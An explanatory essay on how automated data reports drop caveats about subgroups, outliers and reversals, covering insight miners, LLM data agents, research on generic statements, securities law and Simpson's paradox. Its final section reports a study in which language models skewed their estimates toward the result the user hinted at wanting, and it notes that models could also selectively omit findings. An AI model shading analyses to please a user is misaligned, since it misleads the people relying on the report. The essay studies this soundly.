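# Omitted caveats in automated analysis: how a correct but generic report can mislead about subgroups and outliers

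## How an automated report is made, and where a caveat can be lost

In an automated report, software describes data or documents in writing, today usually with a language model (a program that has learned from large amounts of text to generate more of it). Some reports are a line or two under a chart in business software, while others are several pages written in reply to a spreadsheet and a question. The reader gets sentences instead of the underlying table, which they may never open.

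Such sentences can contain errors of commission, which add or alter something wrongly, such as a false figure or an invented cause. They can also contain errors of omission, which leave out something that should be there, even if every statement in the report is true. The missing piece is often a caveat, a statement that limits how far, for whom or how surely a finding holds. A scope condition is a caveat that names the group, period or setting to which a finding applies, such as "among participants under 50". Not every caveat is worth including. A caveat is material if knowing it would change a reader's decision.

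Many of these caveats arise from subgroups and outliers. A subgroup is a part of the data whose records share a feature, such as age or region. An outlier is a record far from the rest, either because of an error or because the case is exceptional.

### An invented training course

Suppose a training course has 1,000 participants, and the organisers keep a table of how much each person's weekly earnings changed. Earnings rose by an average of £30 among the 900 participants under 50 and fell by an average of £70 among the 100 aged 50 or over. The overall average change is therefore (900 × 30 − 100 × 70) / 1,000, or +£20.

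One of the under-50s has an entry of +£9,000, because somebody typed a yearly rise into the weekly column. That entry counts towards both the £30 and the £20.

The automated report on this table reads, "Weekly earnings rose by £20 on average." The arithmetic is right, but the report does not mention age or the £9,000 entry. It also does not show whether the software looked for either.

### From the table to the reader

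The software (or its user) gets from the table to that sentence in five steps: it chooses what to compute, computes it, selects some of the results, writes prose about them, and shortens the prose. For the course, it might average earnings over everybody, or by age, region, sex, or any pair of these. Most of the possible calculations are never run, and most of the results are left out of the prose. Shortening can easily turn "Weekly earnings rose by £20 on average" into "The course raises earnings", which is a generic statement, a sentence about a whole category with no quantity in it.

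The two main kinds of system differ mostly in how they make the first choice. Insight miners search a table for patterns from a fixed list, while data agents start from questions.

### Insight miners

Tools for exploring tables used to require the user to name the groups to compare. Tang, Han and colleagues (2017) describe their *Extracting Top-K Insights from Multi-dimensional Data* as the first attempt to find the most interesting comparisons automatically. An insight miner works through combinations of groups and columns, tests each for patterns such as trends, and lists the few highest-scoring patterns. *QuickInsights* (Ding, Han and colleagues, 2019) describes the insight miner that Microsoft built into Power BI, its business-reporting software.

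The miner stores each finding as a record with five fields. One of their examples is a rise in sales of tablet computers in China:

| Field | What it holds | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Type | The kind of pattern | Trend |
| Subspace | The filters that pick out the rows | Country: China |
| Breakdown | The column that splits those rows into groups | Year |
| Measure | The number to compare, and how to combine it | Sum of sales |
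| Score | How interesting the finding is, from 0 to 1 | Depends on the data |

The subspace field records a finding's scope in machine-readable form. *Data Insights as Data* (Wu, Luan and colleagues, 2025), which builds on the same miner, defines it as a set of filters that "specify the data scope". The paper's software shows each finding as a chart with a brief text description. Removing the filter produces a different record, but in prose "tablet sales in China are rising" can be shortened to "tablet sales are rising", which reads just as well and may be false.

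An empty subspace field is also easy to misread. Ding and colleagues omit any filter set to "any value", for brevity, so a finding about the whole table shows no filter. The record behind the course report would show none either. The blank means that the figure covers all participants together, not that earnings rose in each group, which the miner may never have tested.

Whether the miner tests a group depends partly on the group's size. It scores a finding by multiplying its impact, which is the group's share of the whole table, by its significance, which comes from a statistical test of the pattern against an uninteresting baseline. If the miner measures share by counting rows, as Ding and colleagues did in their experiments, any finding limited to the older course participants has an impact of 0.1 and cannot score above 0.1, while a finding about the under-50s can reach 0.9. In those experiments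 the miner kept the ten best findings of each type, so once it has ten of one type that score above 0.1, it skips the older group's candidate of that type without testing it. It also drops every group with an impact below 0.01 (here, fewer than ten people), along with all the smaller groups inside it. The experiments allowed at most two filters per finding, which excludes findings about women over 50 in a particular region because they need three. The search also has a time limit, and across 447 real datasets, a five-second search found 63% of the top findings that an unlimited search would return.

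A miner can still find the age gap in the course data. If it analyses the whole table with age as the breakdown, the impact is 1, and the £70 fall can appear as a bar pointing the opposite way from the rest. The small group is at much less of a disadvantage as one side of a comparison than as the subject of a finding.

The £9,000 entry is harder to catch. Many of these tools look for outliers, and *Characterizing Automated Data Insights* (2020), a review of 20 papers, includes them among its twelve types of finding. But QuickInsights tests combined values such as sums and averages. It can flag a region or a month that stands out, but a single mistyped entry is averaged into its group before the test begins, unless the data are broken down by individual participant.

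The record of a pattern can include its exceptions. *MetaInsight* (Ma, Ding and colleagues, 2021) describes a miner that compares one pattern across sibling groups, treats it as general if more than half of them share it, and stores the deviating groups with it. In the paper's example of California house sales, most cities had their worst month in April, but San Diego had its worst in July. An exception can be a group with a different high or low point, another kind of pattern, or no pattern. In a survey of 473 employees about working from home, the miner found that most people's answers about their productivity were favourable, except among those who strongly agreed that their workspace was inadequate. A panel of only three data analysts rated such findings much higher for helping them understand the data, at 3.90 out of 5 against 2.46 for findings from an older miner.

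The designers wanted exceptions to appear because they give an analyst something to follow up, so they deduct a small amount from the score of a finding that has none. But under the same formula, findings also score higher for being concise. With the published settings, a pattern shared by all ten groups gets a conciseness score of 0.94, while one shared by nine groups with a single exception gets 0.74. If the two have equal impact, the pattern without an exception still ranks higher.

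### Data agents

A data agent is a language model that writes and runs code on a dataset and reports what it finds. *AGENTADA* (Abaskohi, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) describes one that receives a table, a goal and a description of the person who wants the analysis. A language model writes questions about the data. For each question, the system picks a method from a library of 74, writes code and runs it, with up to three attempts if the code crashes. A model that can read images then writes an answer from the resulting plot and key statistics, and the system condenses it into bullet points. The last step shortens the text again by merging the answers to all the questions into the insights that the user reads.

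What each step has in front of it matters a good deal here. Zhu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *InsightEval*, used a chain of this kind, with people checking the results, to build a set of test cases for data agents, and they write out the inputs of every step. After the code has run and produced its output, the language model writes three texts:

- the answer, from the output, the goal and the question;
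- the insight, from the goal, the column descriptions, the question and the answer;
- the summary, from the goal, the questions and the insights.

The output is an input to the answer and to nothing after it. If the code printed average earnings by age band, and the answer drawn from it reads "the mean change is £20", the age bands are out of reach for the steps that write the insight and the summary. (An agent that keeps its code, output and draft in one running session could in principle go back and look. That it could does not mean that it will.)

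The questions limit what the report can cover. Zhu and colleagues chose ten per table, spread over six types. If none of the ten concerns age, no code groups the participants by age. Abaskohi and colleagues' system narrows the report further. Before it has any answers, it predicts three themes for the insights from the dataset description, the goal and the list of questions, then passes those themes to the step that writes the insights. A surprising finding that fits none of the three themes probably has little chance of being reported, though they did not test this. They used both people and an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's output) to grade their agent's answers on six criteria, including depth, coherence and relevance to the goal. None of the six covers whether an answer states whom a finding applies to.

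Some systems mix the two approaches. In *QUIS* (2024), generated questions steer a statistical search, and each finding again has a subspace among its fields. Satyrn, which Sterbentz, Barrie and colleagues, in *Analysis Augmented Report Generation*, present, gives the calculation to a fixed analysis engine. The engine puts each result into a template to make a plain factual sentence, and a language model turns the sentences into a report. One of their examples ranks American states by average wildfire size, counting only fires above a size of 30. The sentence template has slots for the state, the rank and the measure. It has none for the filter. The size condition goes into a general description elsewhere in the instructions to the language model, and it reaches the reader only if the model puts it back in. (Another of their examples shows a commission at the same step: the factual sentence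 gives Oregon's rank by median fire size, and the finished report has "average fire size".)

Sterbentz and colleagues checked 3,319 claims in 200 reports by hand. The data supported 58% of the claims made by GPT-4 with Code Interpreter, an early data agent, and Satyrn was about 30 percentage points more accurate. Their method checks only the claims a report makes. If a report gives a ranking but omits its size condition, the ranking still matches the factual sentence from the template, so it would pass as accurate under their rules.

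### Four points of loss

If the age split or the £9,000 entry belonged in the course report, it could have been lost at any of four points.

1. The software never computed the exception. A data agent that averages the earnings column and stops there has no figure for the over-50s anywhere, and if it never looked at the largest entries it has nothing on the £9,000 either. An insight miner ends up in the same position when a group is too small for its threshold or when its time runs out.
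2. The software computed or plotted the exception, but did not notice it. The code prints the averages by age band, or draws a histogram with one bar far out to the right, and the answer drawn from that output gives only the overall mean. For software, "noticing" means no more than that the exception gets into a stored finding or an intermediate text. In a miner the significance test does this job.
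3. The software noticed the exception and did not report it. One of the agent's intermediate answers reads "participants aged 50 or over lost £70 a week", but the goal was to find out whether earnings rose, and the text written to that goal leaves the answer out. A miner does the equivalent when it stores a finding that then ranks too low for the list on the user's screen.
4. The software reported the exception, and shortening removed it. The full version has the age split on its second page. The bullet points, or the summary that somebody pastes into an email, have only the £20.

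The final report reads the same wherever the caveat was lost, but the way to find the caveat depends on the stage. If the software never computed the exception, its logs contain no trace of it, and only a new analysis of the table will reveal it. If the software computed the exception but did not identify it as one, it is still in the code's output. If the writing step dropped it, the intermediate answers or stored findings state it explicitly. If it was lost when the report was shortened, comparing the short version with the long one will reveal it without the data.

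## When a true statement misleads by leaving something out

"Weekly earnings rose by £20 on average" is true of the training course, but it will probably lead a city official planning a course for older workers to believe something false. The usual explanation comes from the philosopher Paul Grice, who argued in his 1967 lectures on conversation that listeners learn a good deal by assuming the speaker is cooperating. One rule he thought cooperative speakers follow is the maxim of quantity: say as much as the purpose of the exchange requires, and no more.

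Applied to reports, the argument runs:

1. Readers expect a report to include whatever matters for its purpose.
2. An exception that reverses the finding for some people would matter.
3. The report mentions no exception, so readers conclude that there is none.
4. If there is one, a true sentence has left them with a false belief.

### Does silence suggest that there are no exceptions?

A true sentence can leave readers with a false belief. A writer could add "but fell by £70 among participants aged 50 or over" to the original sentence without contradicting it, so the sentence never ruled out exceptions, and readers only inferred that there were none.

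Grice was describing cooperation between people, who have purposes and can share them with a listener. A reader who knows that a program picked a sentence out of thousands of possible ones has less reason to assume that it is the useful one. But without that assumption, the reader would have to treat the report as an arbitrary true fact about the table, and nobody would plan a course based on that. Anyone who acts on an automated report is presumably relying on something like Grice's maxim.

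When a report mentions no exceptions, readers are more likely to infer that the differences between people were unrelated to anything they care about, such as age, than that there were no exceptions at all. The phrase "on average" implies that people differed, and most readers know that some participants must have done worse than the average. But the weaker inference is also false here, and it is enough to lead the city into a bad decision.

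The inference also depends on what the writer knew. In one of Grice's examples, somebody asks where a friend lives and gets the answer "Somewhere in the South of France." The answer is vaguer than the question called for, and the natural explanation is that the speaker doesn't know the town. So silence can mean that the writer doesn't know more, as well as that there is nothing to add, and a precise figure makes ignorance look less likely. A person who worked out the £20 by hand would have read down the column, and might well have paused at the £9,000. A data agent can produce the same £20 with one line of code that doesn't use the age column. Readers see the same sentence in both cases, but only with the person is it reasonable to infer that someone checked the data and found nothing else worth mentioning.

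### Generic statements

Some sentences can mislead even a reader who makes no assumptions about how the writer worked. Shortening the course report to "The course raises earnings" turns it into a generic statement, and people read generics in a lopsided way.

Generics tolerate exceptions, but the number they tolerate follows no simple rule. *Differentiation and Generic Sentences*, a 2025 paper, gives a neat pair of examples. People accept "Birds lay eggs", although only mature, healthy females do, and they reject "Birds are female", although more birds are female than lay eggs. They also accept "Mosquitoes carry diseases", which is true of relatively few mosquitoes, and reject "Germans are right-handed", which is true of most Germans. (These stock examples deserve some caution. Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024), in *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, asked people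 about standard examples from the linguistic literature and found less agreement with some of them than linguists had assumed.)

Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman (2010), in *Generic statements require little evidence for acceptance but have powerful implications*, tested what people conclude from a generic statement and what they require before accepting one. They used invented animals so that participants couldn't draw on existing knowledge. One group read a sentence such as "Lorches have purple feathers" and estimated what percentage of lorches have them. Another group learned the percentage (10, 30, 50, 70 or 90) and judged whether the same sentence was true.

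The estimates averaged about 95%. The average score on the true-or-false task was about 70%, and some participants accepted generics that held for only 10% or 30% of the animals. Each participant's score was the average of the percentages at which they answered "true", so the 70% is not a threshold. Someone who accepted the sentences at 50, 70 and 90% scored 70, and someone who accepted them at every level scored 50.

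For sentences with "most", such as "Most morseths have silver fur", the two averages matched. Evidently, people can handle percentages when the sentence includes a quantity. But "most" was the only comparison, so the experiment doesn't show whether "typically" or "usually" would produce a similar gap.

Cella, Marchak and colleagues (2022), in *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds*, repeated the experiment with 112 adults and added a 100% level. The original levels stopped at 90%, so the original researchers had to assign a score of 100% to anyone who rejected every sentence. The gap was nearly two standard deviations, slightly larger than in the original. In a second experiment, half of the 213 adults read about animals and half about invented groups of people, which are closer to the subgroups in a data report. A separate test confirmed that people expect members of a human group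 to vary more than members of an animal species. This gave some reason to expect a smaller gap for human groups, but the gap was about the same size for both. It also held for dangerous traits such as carrying a deadly virus. Brandone, Gelman and Hedglen (2015) had already found the gap in children.

Cella and colleagues describe a model by the psychologists Tessler and Goodman that offers one explanation of why a well-meaning speaker might choose a sentence that leaves the listener far from the truth. A sentence with "most" is true if more than half of the category has the property. In this model, a generic also has a threshold, but the speaker doesn't state it, and listeners assume it is high unless they know that such properties are rare. The speaker uses the generic if it will bring the listener closer to the truth than silence would.

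Suppose 60% of lorches have purple feathers, and a listener who has heard nothing about them would guess 5%. If the generic "Lorches have purple feathers" moves that guess to 95%, it goes from 55 percentage points too low to 35 too high, which is closer but still wrong. (The full model uses probabilities rather than single guesses.) With three more words, "About 60% of lorches have purple feathers" would have removed the error.

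An average supports a generic statement even less than a percentage does. A reader who takes "The course raises earnings" the way people took the sentences about lorches will think that nearly every participant gained. The 900 under-50s gained £30 on average, but that could happen even if most of them gained nothing.

### Laypeople, scientists and language models

Real findings are very different from invented animals because readers already know something about the subject. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, took 18 one-sentence conclusions from articles in leading psychology and medical journals, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events." They wrote each one as a generic, in the past tense, and with a hedge ("might" or "the study suggests that"). Each survey had six sentences in each form, and the forms rotated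 between surveys.

The respondents were 192 laypeople with at most an undergraduate degree and 240 experts with a postgraduate or professional degree. The researchers also collected 50 responses each from two language models, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. Respondents rated each sentence on five-point scales for how widely it applied (from "only to the people studied" to "all people"), how credible it was, and how likely they were to follow it up or use it.

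Respondents as a whole rated generics as applying more widely than past-tense versions (by 0.36 points) or hedged ones (by 0.30). The groups also read the generics differently. The table gives each group's difference from laypeople, in points on the five-point scale.

| Group | How widely the generic applies | How credible it is |
|---|---|---|
| Psychologists | −0.32 | −0.22 |
| Biomedical researchers | −0.48 | −0.24 |
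| ChatGPT-5 | +0.25 | +1.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | +0.53 | +0.69 |

DeepSeek's average rating of how widely a generic statement applied was a full point higher than biomedical researchers' average. Peters and colleagues had predicted that the models would give lower ratings than laypeople, but the models gave higher ones.

Advanced education alone does not seem to explain the experts' caution. Natural scientists, engineers and humanities scholars did not differ significantly from laypeople, though those groups were small. If the caution comes from knowing the field, a city official with a doctorate in chemistry may read a report on earnings much as a layperson would.

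The past tense gave less protection than one might hope. When a past-tense sentence replaced a generic, psychologists lowered their ratings of its reach by 0.49 points more than laypeople did. That widens the difference between the two groups from 0.32 points for generics to 0.81 for past-tense sentences. The longer version of the course report is in the past tense, and a lay reader may take "rose" to be nearly as general as "raises". (At least the past tense costs nothing in credibility. Respondents rated past-tense sentences very slightly more credible than generics.)

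Peters and colleagues also asked which wording would best report a statistically significant, medium-sized effect. Only 6% of the human respondents chose the generic, while 64% chose "this study suggests". ChatGPT-5 selected the generic in 52% of its responses, in one case on the grounds that hedging can "dilute the message". DeepSeek was closer to the humans, with 56% for "this study suggests". A preference like ChatGPT-5's could partly explain why language models often turn qualified findings into generics when they summarise research, but survey answers are weak evidence about how a model writes.

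The ratings are also limited because respondents saw each sentence without a surrounding article, and the scale did not distinguish "this sentence makes a claim about all people" from "I believe this is true of all people." Fifty responses from one model are not equivalent to responses from fifty readers. None of these experiments used an automated data report, so applying their results to the course means inferring from sentences about animals, social groups and medical or psychological research.

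### Every summary leaves things out

Any summary has to leave something out. Under the second half of Grice's maxim of quantity, a speaker should not give more information than the purpose requires, so a critic who objects to every missing caveat is asking for a report that breaks the maxim by saying too much.

In *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, Grawitch criticises a 2025 study by Peters and Chin-Yee of nearly 5,000 AI-generated summaries. The study counted a summary as overgeneralised if it went beyond the wording of the original text, usually an abstract. Grawitch replies that abstracts are among the most cautious parts of a paper, and that scientists routinely go much further in their discussion sections. Grawitch adds that readers expect a summary to make findings intelligible "without reproducing every caveat or boundary condition." On this view, the study measures how far the summaries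 departed from the original wording, but doesn't establish which departures were unreasonable.

Grawitch is right that not every missing caveat is a fault. One reasonable test is materiality, under which an omission is a fault if the missing caveat would have changed the reader's decision.

Suppose the city reads the £20 report and extends the course to 1,000 people over 50. It expects their earnings to rise by 1,000 × £20, or £20,000 a week in total. If the past pattern holds, they will fall by 1,000 × £70, or £70,000 a week. Had the city known about the age split, it would not have extended the course, so the split is material. (Whether the course caused either change is a further question. The table has no comparison group of people who did not take it, and that is probably a material caveat as well.)

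The same caveat can be immaterial to another city. Let *p* be the share of new participants who are 50 or over. If the past pattern holds, the average change in pounds a week will be

30(1 − *p*) − 70*p* = 30 − 100*p*.

The average weekly gain per person is £20 when *p*, the share of applicants aged 50 or over, is 0.1, as in the original course, and zero when *p* is 0.3. A city where 10% of applicants are 50 or over will get the £20 it expected. If the city can only run the course for everybody or cancel it, the age split doesn't affect its decision. But if it can offer older applicants something else, the split matters, because running the course for only the 900 under-50s would raise the total gain from £20,000 to £27,000 a week.

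A material caveat can also be short. In *What's Left Unsaid?*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied misleading omissions in news previews, the headline and picture people see on social media before they click. They used language models to write down what a reader would gather from the preview and from the full article, and counted a preview as misleading if the difference substantially changed the apparent nature or implications of the event. They had a model rewrite the misleading headlines with at most three extra words. Human annotators checked 100 of the corrections, and their verdicts matched the automatic ones more than 94% of the time. The study set aside headlines that no rewriting could fix, so its results do not show how often three words are enough. Three extra words are enough for the course: "Average weekly earnings rose £30 for under-50s, fell £70 otherwise."

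### When the software does not know the decision

Whether an omission is material depends on the decision the report will inform, and the software may not know what that decision is. Some data agents, like the one Abaskohi and colleagues built, get some indication of it from the user's goal and a description of the user. But the goal "find out whether earnings rose" includes nothing about a plan to enrol older people, and the report may reach a reader who doesn't fit the description.

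Different readers of the course report need different caveats. A funder might agree to pay for a repeat of the course, with the same mix of ages, if participants gain at least £15 a week on average. The typing error affects that decision, but the age split does not. If £9,000 was a yearly rise, the weekly figure should have been about £173, and correcting it lowers the overall average from £20 to about £11. The city planning a course for people over 50 needs to know about the age split instead. Correcting the typing error doesn't change the £70 fall, because the mistyped entry belongs to a younger participant.

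American securities law has a similar difficulty, since investors want different things. Its test is what a reasonable investor would consider important, not what each investor had in mind. A designer of reporting software could likewise write for the decisions a typical reader might face. That would cover the age split, because extending a course to new people is an obvious use of the report, but it would not cover the needs of a reader with an unusual plan.

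Another approach is to state the scope and let readers judge it. "Of the 1,000 participants, 900 were under 50" would alert anyone with mostly older applicants, and the software would not have to guess who they are. But a table with 20 columns offers at least 20 such facts, and a page of them could hide the important caveat about as well as omitting it would.

The test also applies when the software never computed the exception. The software cannot weigh a figure it does not have, but it can report that the check is missing. For example, "Nobody has broken these results down by age" is a material caveat for the city, which could ask for the breakdown before spending any money. The report can leave out that nobody has broken the results down by first letter of surname, since no reader needs to know that.

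### Half-truths and pure omissions

Courts have had to decide when an omission is misleading, and one recent ruling used a narrower test than whether the omitted fact was material. In *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024), an investor sued a company whose subsidiary stored No. 6 fuel oil, which typically contains close to 3% sulphur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a rule capping the sulphur in shipping fuel at 0.5% by 2020. The company did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for this oil was declining, and its share price fell 41%.

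Item 303, a disclosure regulation, requires companies to report known trends that are reasonably likely to affect their revenue. The investor argued that breaking this duty also broke Rule 10b-5(b), an anti-fraud rule. That rule prohibits false statements and the omission of material facts if leaving them out makes the "statements made" misleading.

The US Supreme Court unanimously held that the second prohibition covers half-truths but not pure omissions. A half-truth is an accurate statement made while "omitting critical qualifying information". In a pure omission, the speaker says nothing, and the circumstances give that silence no special meaning. A duty to disclose does not turn a pure omission into a half-truth, so the investor still had to identify a statement that the silence had made misleading.

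By that standard, "Weekly earnings rose by £20 on average" looks like a half-truth, since it makes a claim about earnings and leaves out the qualification. If a report on the same table covered attendance and satisfaction but never mentioned earnings, leaving out the older group's losses would be a pure omission. The missing figure is material in both cases, since the city might extend the course based on the satisfaction scores and lose just as much money.

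The £9,000 entry is harder to classify. If the report gives the £20 average without mentioning that nobody checked for typing errors, it may be omitting critical qualifying information, or this may be just one more thing the report does not cover. The answer seems to depend on whether readers have come to expect that somebody checked the data behind an average, which Grice's maxim does not settle.

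Securities law is a poor guide to good reporting in one respect, because the Court was deciding what investors can sue for under a fraud rule, and a report can be bad without being fraudulent. But the distinction between half-truths and pure omissions still helps reviewers, who can look for half-truths by asking of each sentence what omitted fact would change its meaning for the reader. They have no such starting point for pure omissions, because the things a report leaves out are endless.

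Securities law addresses omissions by listing facts that must be disclosed. Section 11(a) of the Securities Act of 1933 creates liability for leaving a required material fact out of a registration statement, even if the omission makes no other statement misleading. An organisation could similarly require its automated reports to include entries on subgroups and outliers. Readers would then know that a report missing either entry was incomplete. Each entry would also have to distinguish "none found" from "not examined", which the blank filter field in an insight miner's record does not do.

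### Omission without intent

The fraud rule is meant to catch people who deceive, but many omissions in automated reports are not attempts to deceive. *RCMN* (Yi, 2026), a study of misleading public statements, defines misleadingness as the distance between the interpretation a message encourages and the one the evidence supports, whether or not the individual statements are true. Omission is one of several mechanisms that can produce it. The study labels intent separately, as informative, persuasive or distortive.

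Yi gives the example of a social media post with accurate figures for changes in American poverty under Presidents Trump and Biden. The post encourages readers to credit one president and blame the other, without enough attention to the pandemic and temporary relief programmes. Yi classes the intent as persuasive, but a program working only from the poverty table could produce a similar comparison with no political purpose.

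The omission in the course report could likewise have several causes. A manager who knew about the age split might have told the software to focus on good news. Or the software might have missed the split, or found it and dropped it, without any such instruction. The city ends up with the same false belief each time, but who is to blame and what would prevent a repeat differ. For example, adding an age breakdown to the analysis will not help if the manager deletes it.

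When a company's automated reports keep leaving out the people its product failed, the pattern alone is weak evidence that anyone intended the omission. An insight miner's scoring can exclude findings about small groups without anybody choosing to hide them. But if the company learns that its software does this and keeps publishing the averages without a warning, it has chosen to leave those groups out.

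## Trends that hold for only part of the data

A company that reports only a product's average results could be leaving out several different patterns. The product may have worked less well for some customers, or helped one group and done nothing for the rest. It may even have beaten a rival's product overall while doing worse in every group. Each pattern needs its own caveat, and the analysis software needs a different calculation to detect each one.

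### Varying effects, single-group effects and reversals

Suppose two schools of equal size try a tutoring scheme, and test scores rise by 5 points on average. If scores rose by 8 points in one school and 2 in the other, the scheme had a varying effect, one that is present in every group but differs in size. If they rose by 10 points in one school and not at all in the other, it had a single-group effect. The average is the same in both cases, but a head teacher has much more reason to drop the scheme if it did nothing in their school. A varying effect can also change sign, as in the training course, where younger participants gained and older ones lost.

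Whether an effect varies between patients can depend on whether it is measured in relative or absolute terms. If a drug halves everybody's risk of dying, the risk falls by 10 percentage points for a patient who started at 20%, but by only one point for a patient who started at 2%. Peto (2011), in *Current misconception 3*, points out that low-risk patients cannot gain much in absolute terms, and that doctors need no subgroup analysis to know this. It would be correct to report that the drug halves the risk for everyone, but this would give a low-risk patient little idea of whether the benefit is worth the side effects.

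A reversal, usually called Simpson's paradox, is a comparison that goes one way in every group and the other way when the groups are pooled. This can't happen to a single average, which always lies between the averages of its groups. It takes a comparison between two sets of records with different mixes of groups. The name comes from a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson, although Bonovas and Piovani (2023), in *Simpson’s Paradox in Clinical Research*, trace the observation back to Karl Pearson in 1899. (Some writers also use the name when only some of the groups disagree with the total. That is a varying effect, possibly mixed with other problems.)

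### The kidney-stone figures

The usual real example is *Comparison of treatment of renal calculi by open surgery, percutaneous nephrolithotomy* (1986). The study compared several treatments, including open surgery (treatment A) and percutaneous nephrolithotomy (treatment B), in which a surgeon removes the stone through a small puncture in the back. A treatment counted as successful if the stones were gone or smaller than 2 mm three months later.

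| | A: open surgery | B: puncture |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery did better than the puncture method with both small and large stones, but worse overall, because large stones are harder to treat and open surgery got most of them. Of its 350 patients, 263 had large stones, compared with 80 of 350 for the puncture method, so its overall rate mostly reflects difficult cases.

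One remedy is to work out how each treatment would have done with the same mix of patients, as *Causal Confirmation Measures* does with these data. Of all 700 patients, 51% had small stones and 49% had large ones. With that mix, the success rates are

- A: 0.51 × 93.1% + 0.49 × 73.0% = 83%
- B: 0.51 × 86.7% + 0.49 × 68.8% = 78%.

By coincidence, these are almost exactly the pooled figures with the treatments swapped.

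A column can cause a reversal only if it is strongly enough related to both the treatment and the outcome. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* gives the strengths here as correlations, which run from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one (ignoring direction). The correlation is 0.06 between treatment and success, 0.20 between stone size and success, and 0.52 between stone size and treatment. In an ordinary regression, adding stone size flips the sign of the treatment effect if the product of its two correlations is larger than the correlation between treatment and success. That product is about 0.10 (0.20 × 0.52), which is larger than 0.06, so the sign flips. Software can quickly run this check on every column in a table, but if nobody had recorded stone size, no analysis could have found the reversal.

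### Why the data do not say which figure to use

The figures by stone size are the right ones for a patient choosing a treatment. The stone was there before the operation, and its size could affect both the surgeon's choice of treatment and the chance of success. A column like stone size is called a confounder.

The table doesn't show any of that, though. Suppose the same table came from an experiment that assigned two drugs at random, and the rows were low and high blood pressure a month later. Of the 350 patients on drug A, 263 had high blood pressure, against 80 of the 350 on drug B. Drug A still has the higher recovery rate in each row, but comparing patients with the same blood pressure hides the harm drug A did by raising it. The pooled figures include that harm, so drug B is the better choice.

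The right figure also depends on the question. An insurer who knows only which treatment each kidney-stone patient had, and wants to predict how many will need another operation, should use the pooled rates.

Splitting the data can create a pattern that wasn't there. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (Du, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two unrelated diseases that can each put somebody in hospital. Among hospital patients, those without the first disease are more likely to have the second, because they must have been admitted for another reason. A report on inpatients alone could therefore suggest that one disease protects against the other.

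Software that always uses the subgroup figures, or always uses the total, will sometimes be wrong. The right choice depends on which columns describe things that came before the treatment and what influenced what. A language model has an advantage over an insight miner because it has probably learned, for example, that kidney stones come before kidney operations. When the order isn't clear, the report can give both the subgroup figures and the total, and name the column that defines the subgroups.

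### Language models on reversed data

Du and colleagues built CausalPitfalls, a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) that tests whether language models can handle 15 problems of this kind. For Simpson's paradox, they simulated five datasets, each with more than 500 records and three yes-or-no columns. One dataset records each patient's age group, whether they took a drug, and whether they recovered. The drug seems to help overall but harms both the young and the old. They generated the data from their own equations, so they knew the true effect.

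The question has five versions. The easiest names the column to adjust for and asks whether Simpson's paradox is present. The hardest asks only whether the treatment affects the outcome, "without additional hints". In direct prompting, the models read the raw data and answered without code. In code-assisted prompting, they saw the column names and ten rows, wrote code, and interpreted its output, which is much closer to what a data agent does.

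An answer got full marks if it identified the confounder, described the relationship within each group, and stated that the overall relationship was misleading. It got partial marks if it pointed out the discrepancy but didn't adjust for it properly, and none if it relied on the overall figures alone. GPT-4o marked the answers. Three doctoral students in statistics re-marked 150 answers from across the benchmark. In the category that includes Simpson's paradox, their marks differed from GPT-4o's by an average of 8% of the marks available.

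| Share of marks on Simpson's paradox | Direct | With code |
|---|---|---|
| Average of ten models | 30.6% | 40.8% |
| o4-mini | 46.9% | 76.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 25.7% | 62.3% |
| Mistral-7b | 27.4% | 9.1% |

Code helped the stronger models a lot but hurt some of the smaller ones, partly because their programs often failed to run. When Du and colleagues gave Mistral-7b one chance to fix a program that crashed, its score with code on the whole benchmark rose from 8% to 18%.

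GPT-4.1 with code also scored higher when the questions gave more hints. Over all 15 problems, it got 58% of the marks on the easiest questions and 20% on the hardest. Du and colleagues don't give this breakdown for Simpson's paradox alone. Somebody who uploads a table and asks for the main findings gives even less help than the hardest question, which at least names a treatment and an outcome.

These scores are shares of marks, so 76% does not mean that o4-mini caught three in four reversals. The confounder was also easier to find than in most real tables, because the datasets had only three columns and it had to be the one that the question didn't mention. A sales table might have 20 candidates. But the models had a limit of 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 English words), which may have lowered their marks for detail. All ten models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones can probably do better.

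### When the prompt hints at an answer

*Intelligence Without Integrity* (Allen and Peterson, 2026) tested somewhat newer models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on data with effects in only some groups. The paper simulated five years of prices at 50 hospitals, 18 of which merged with others. The mergers eventually raised prices by 8% in cardiology, 10% in maternity and 7% in the emergency room, but had no effect in oncology, orthopaedics or paediatrics. The average increase across the six departments is about 4.2%, which does not match the effect in any of them.

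The price rises took up to two years to build, so a competent analysis that pools all departments and months finds an increase of only about 2%. Allen and Peterson treated that as a good answer but not the best one, which would identify the three departments and the delay.

Fourteen models received the data, tools for running code, and one of three prompts. The neutral prompt began "I want to determine whether hospitals raise prices post merger." In the other two, the user instead wanted to show that hospitals raise prices, or that they do not. The experiment also used a second dataset, with the same numbers relabelled as shop revenue, and produced 2,160 responses in total.

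The strongest models' estimates tended to rise when the user hinted at wanting to show an increase and to fall towards zero when the user hinted at wanting to show none. The fall was especially large for Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4. Hints also reduced a combined score for method and accuracy, a third of which depended on identifying the right departments.

Allen and Peterson respond to the objection that "I want to show" is a request for the best case for one side, so the models did as they were asked. They say a helpful model could present the findings charitably or suggest other analyses, but should leave the estimates alone. That seems right for a report that somebody will treat as evidence. But with these data, a model could please the user without a wrong estimate, by truthfully saying that prices did not rise in oncology, orthopaedics or paediatrics and leaving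 out the other three departments. Allen and Peterson's main measure tracks how far the estimates moved, so it does not show how often models did this.

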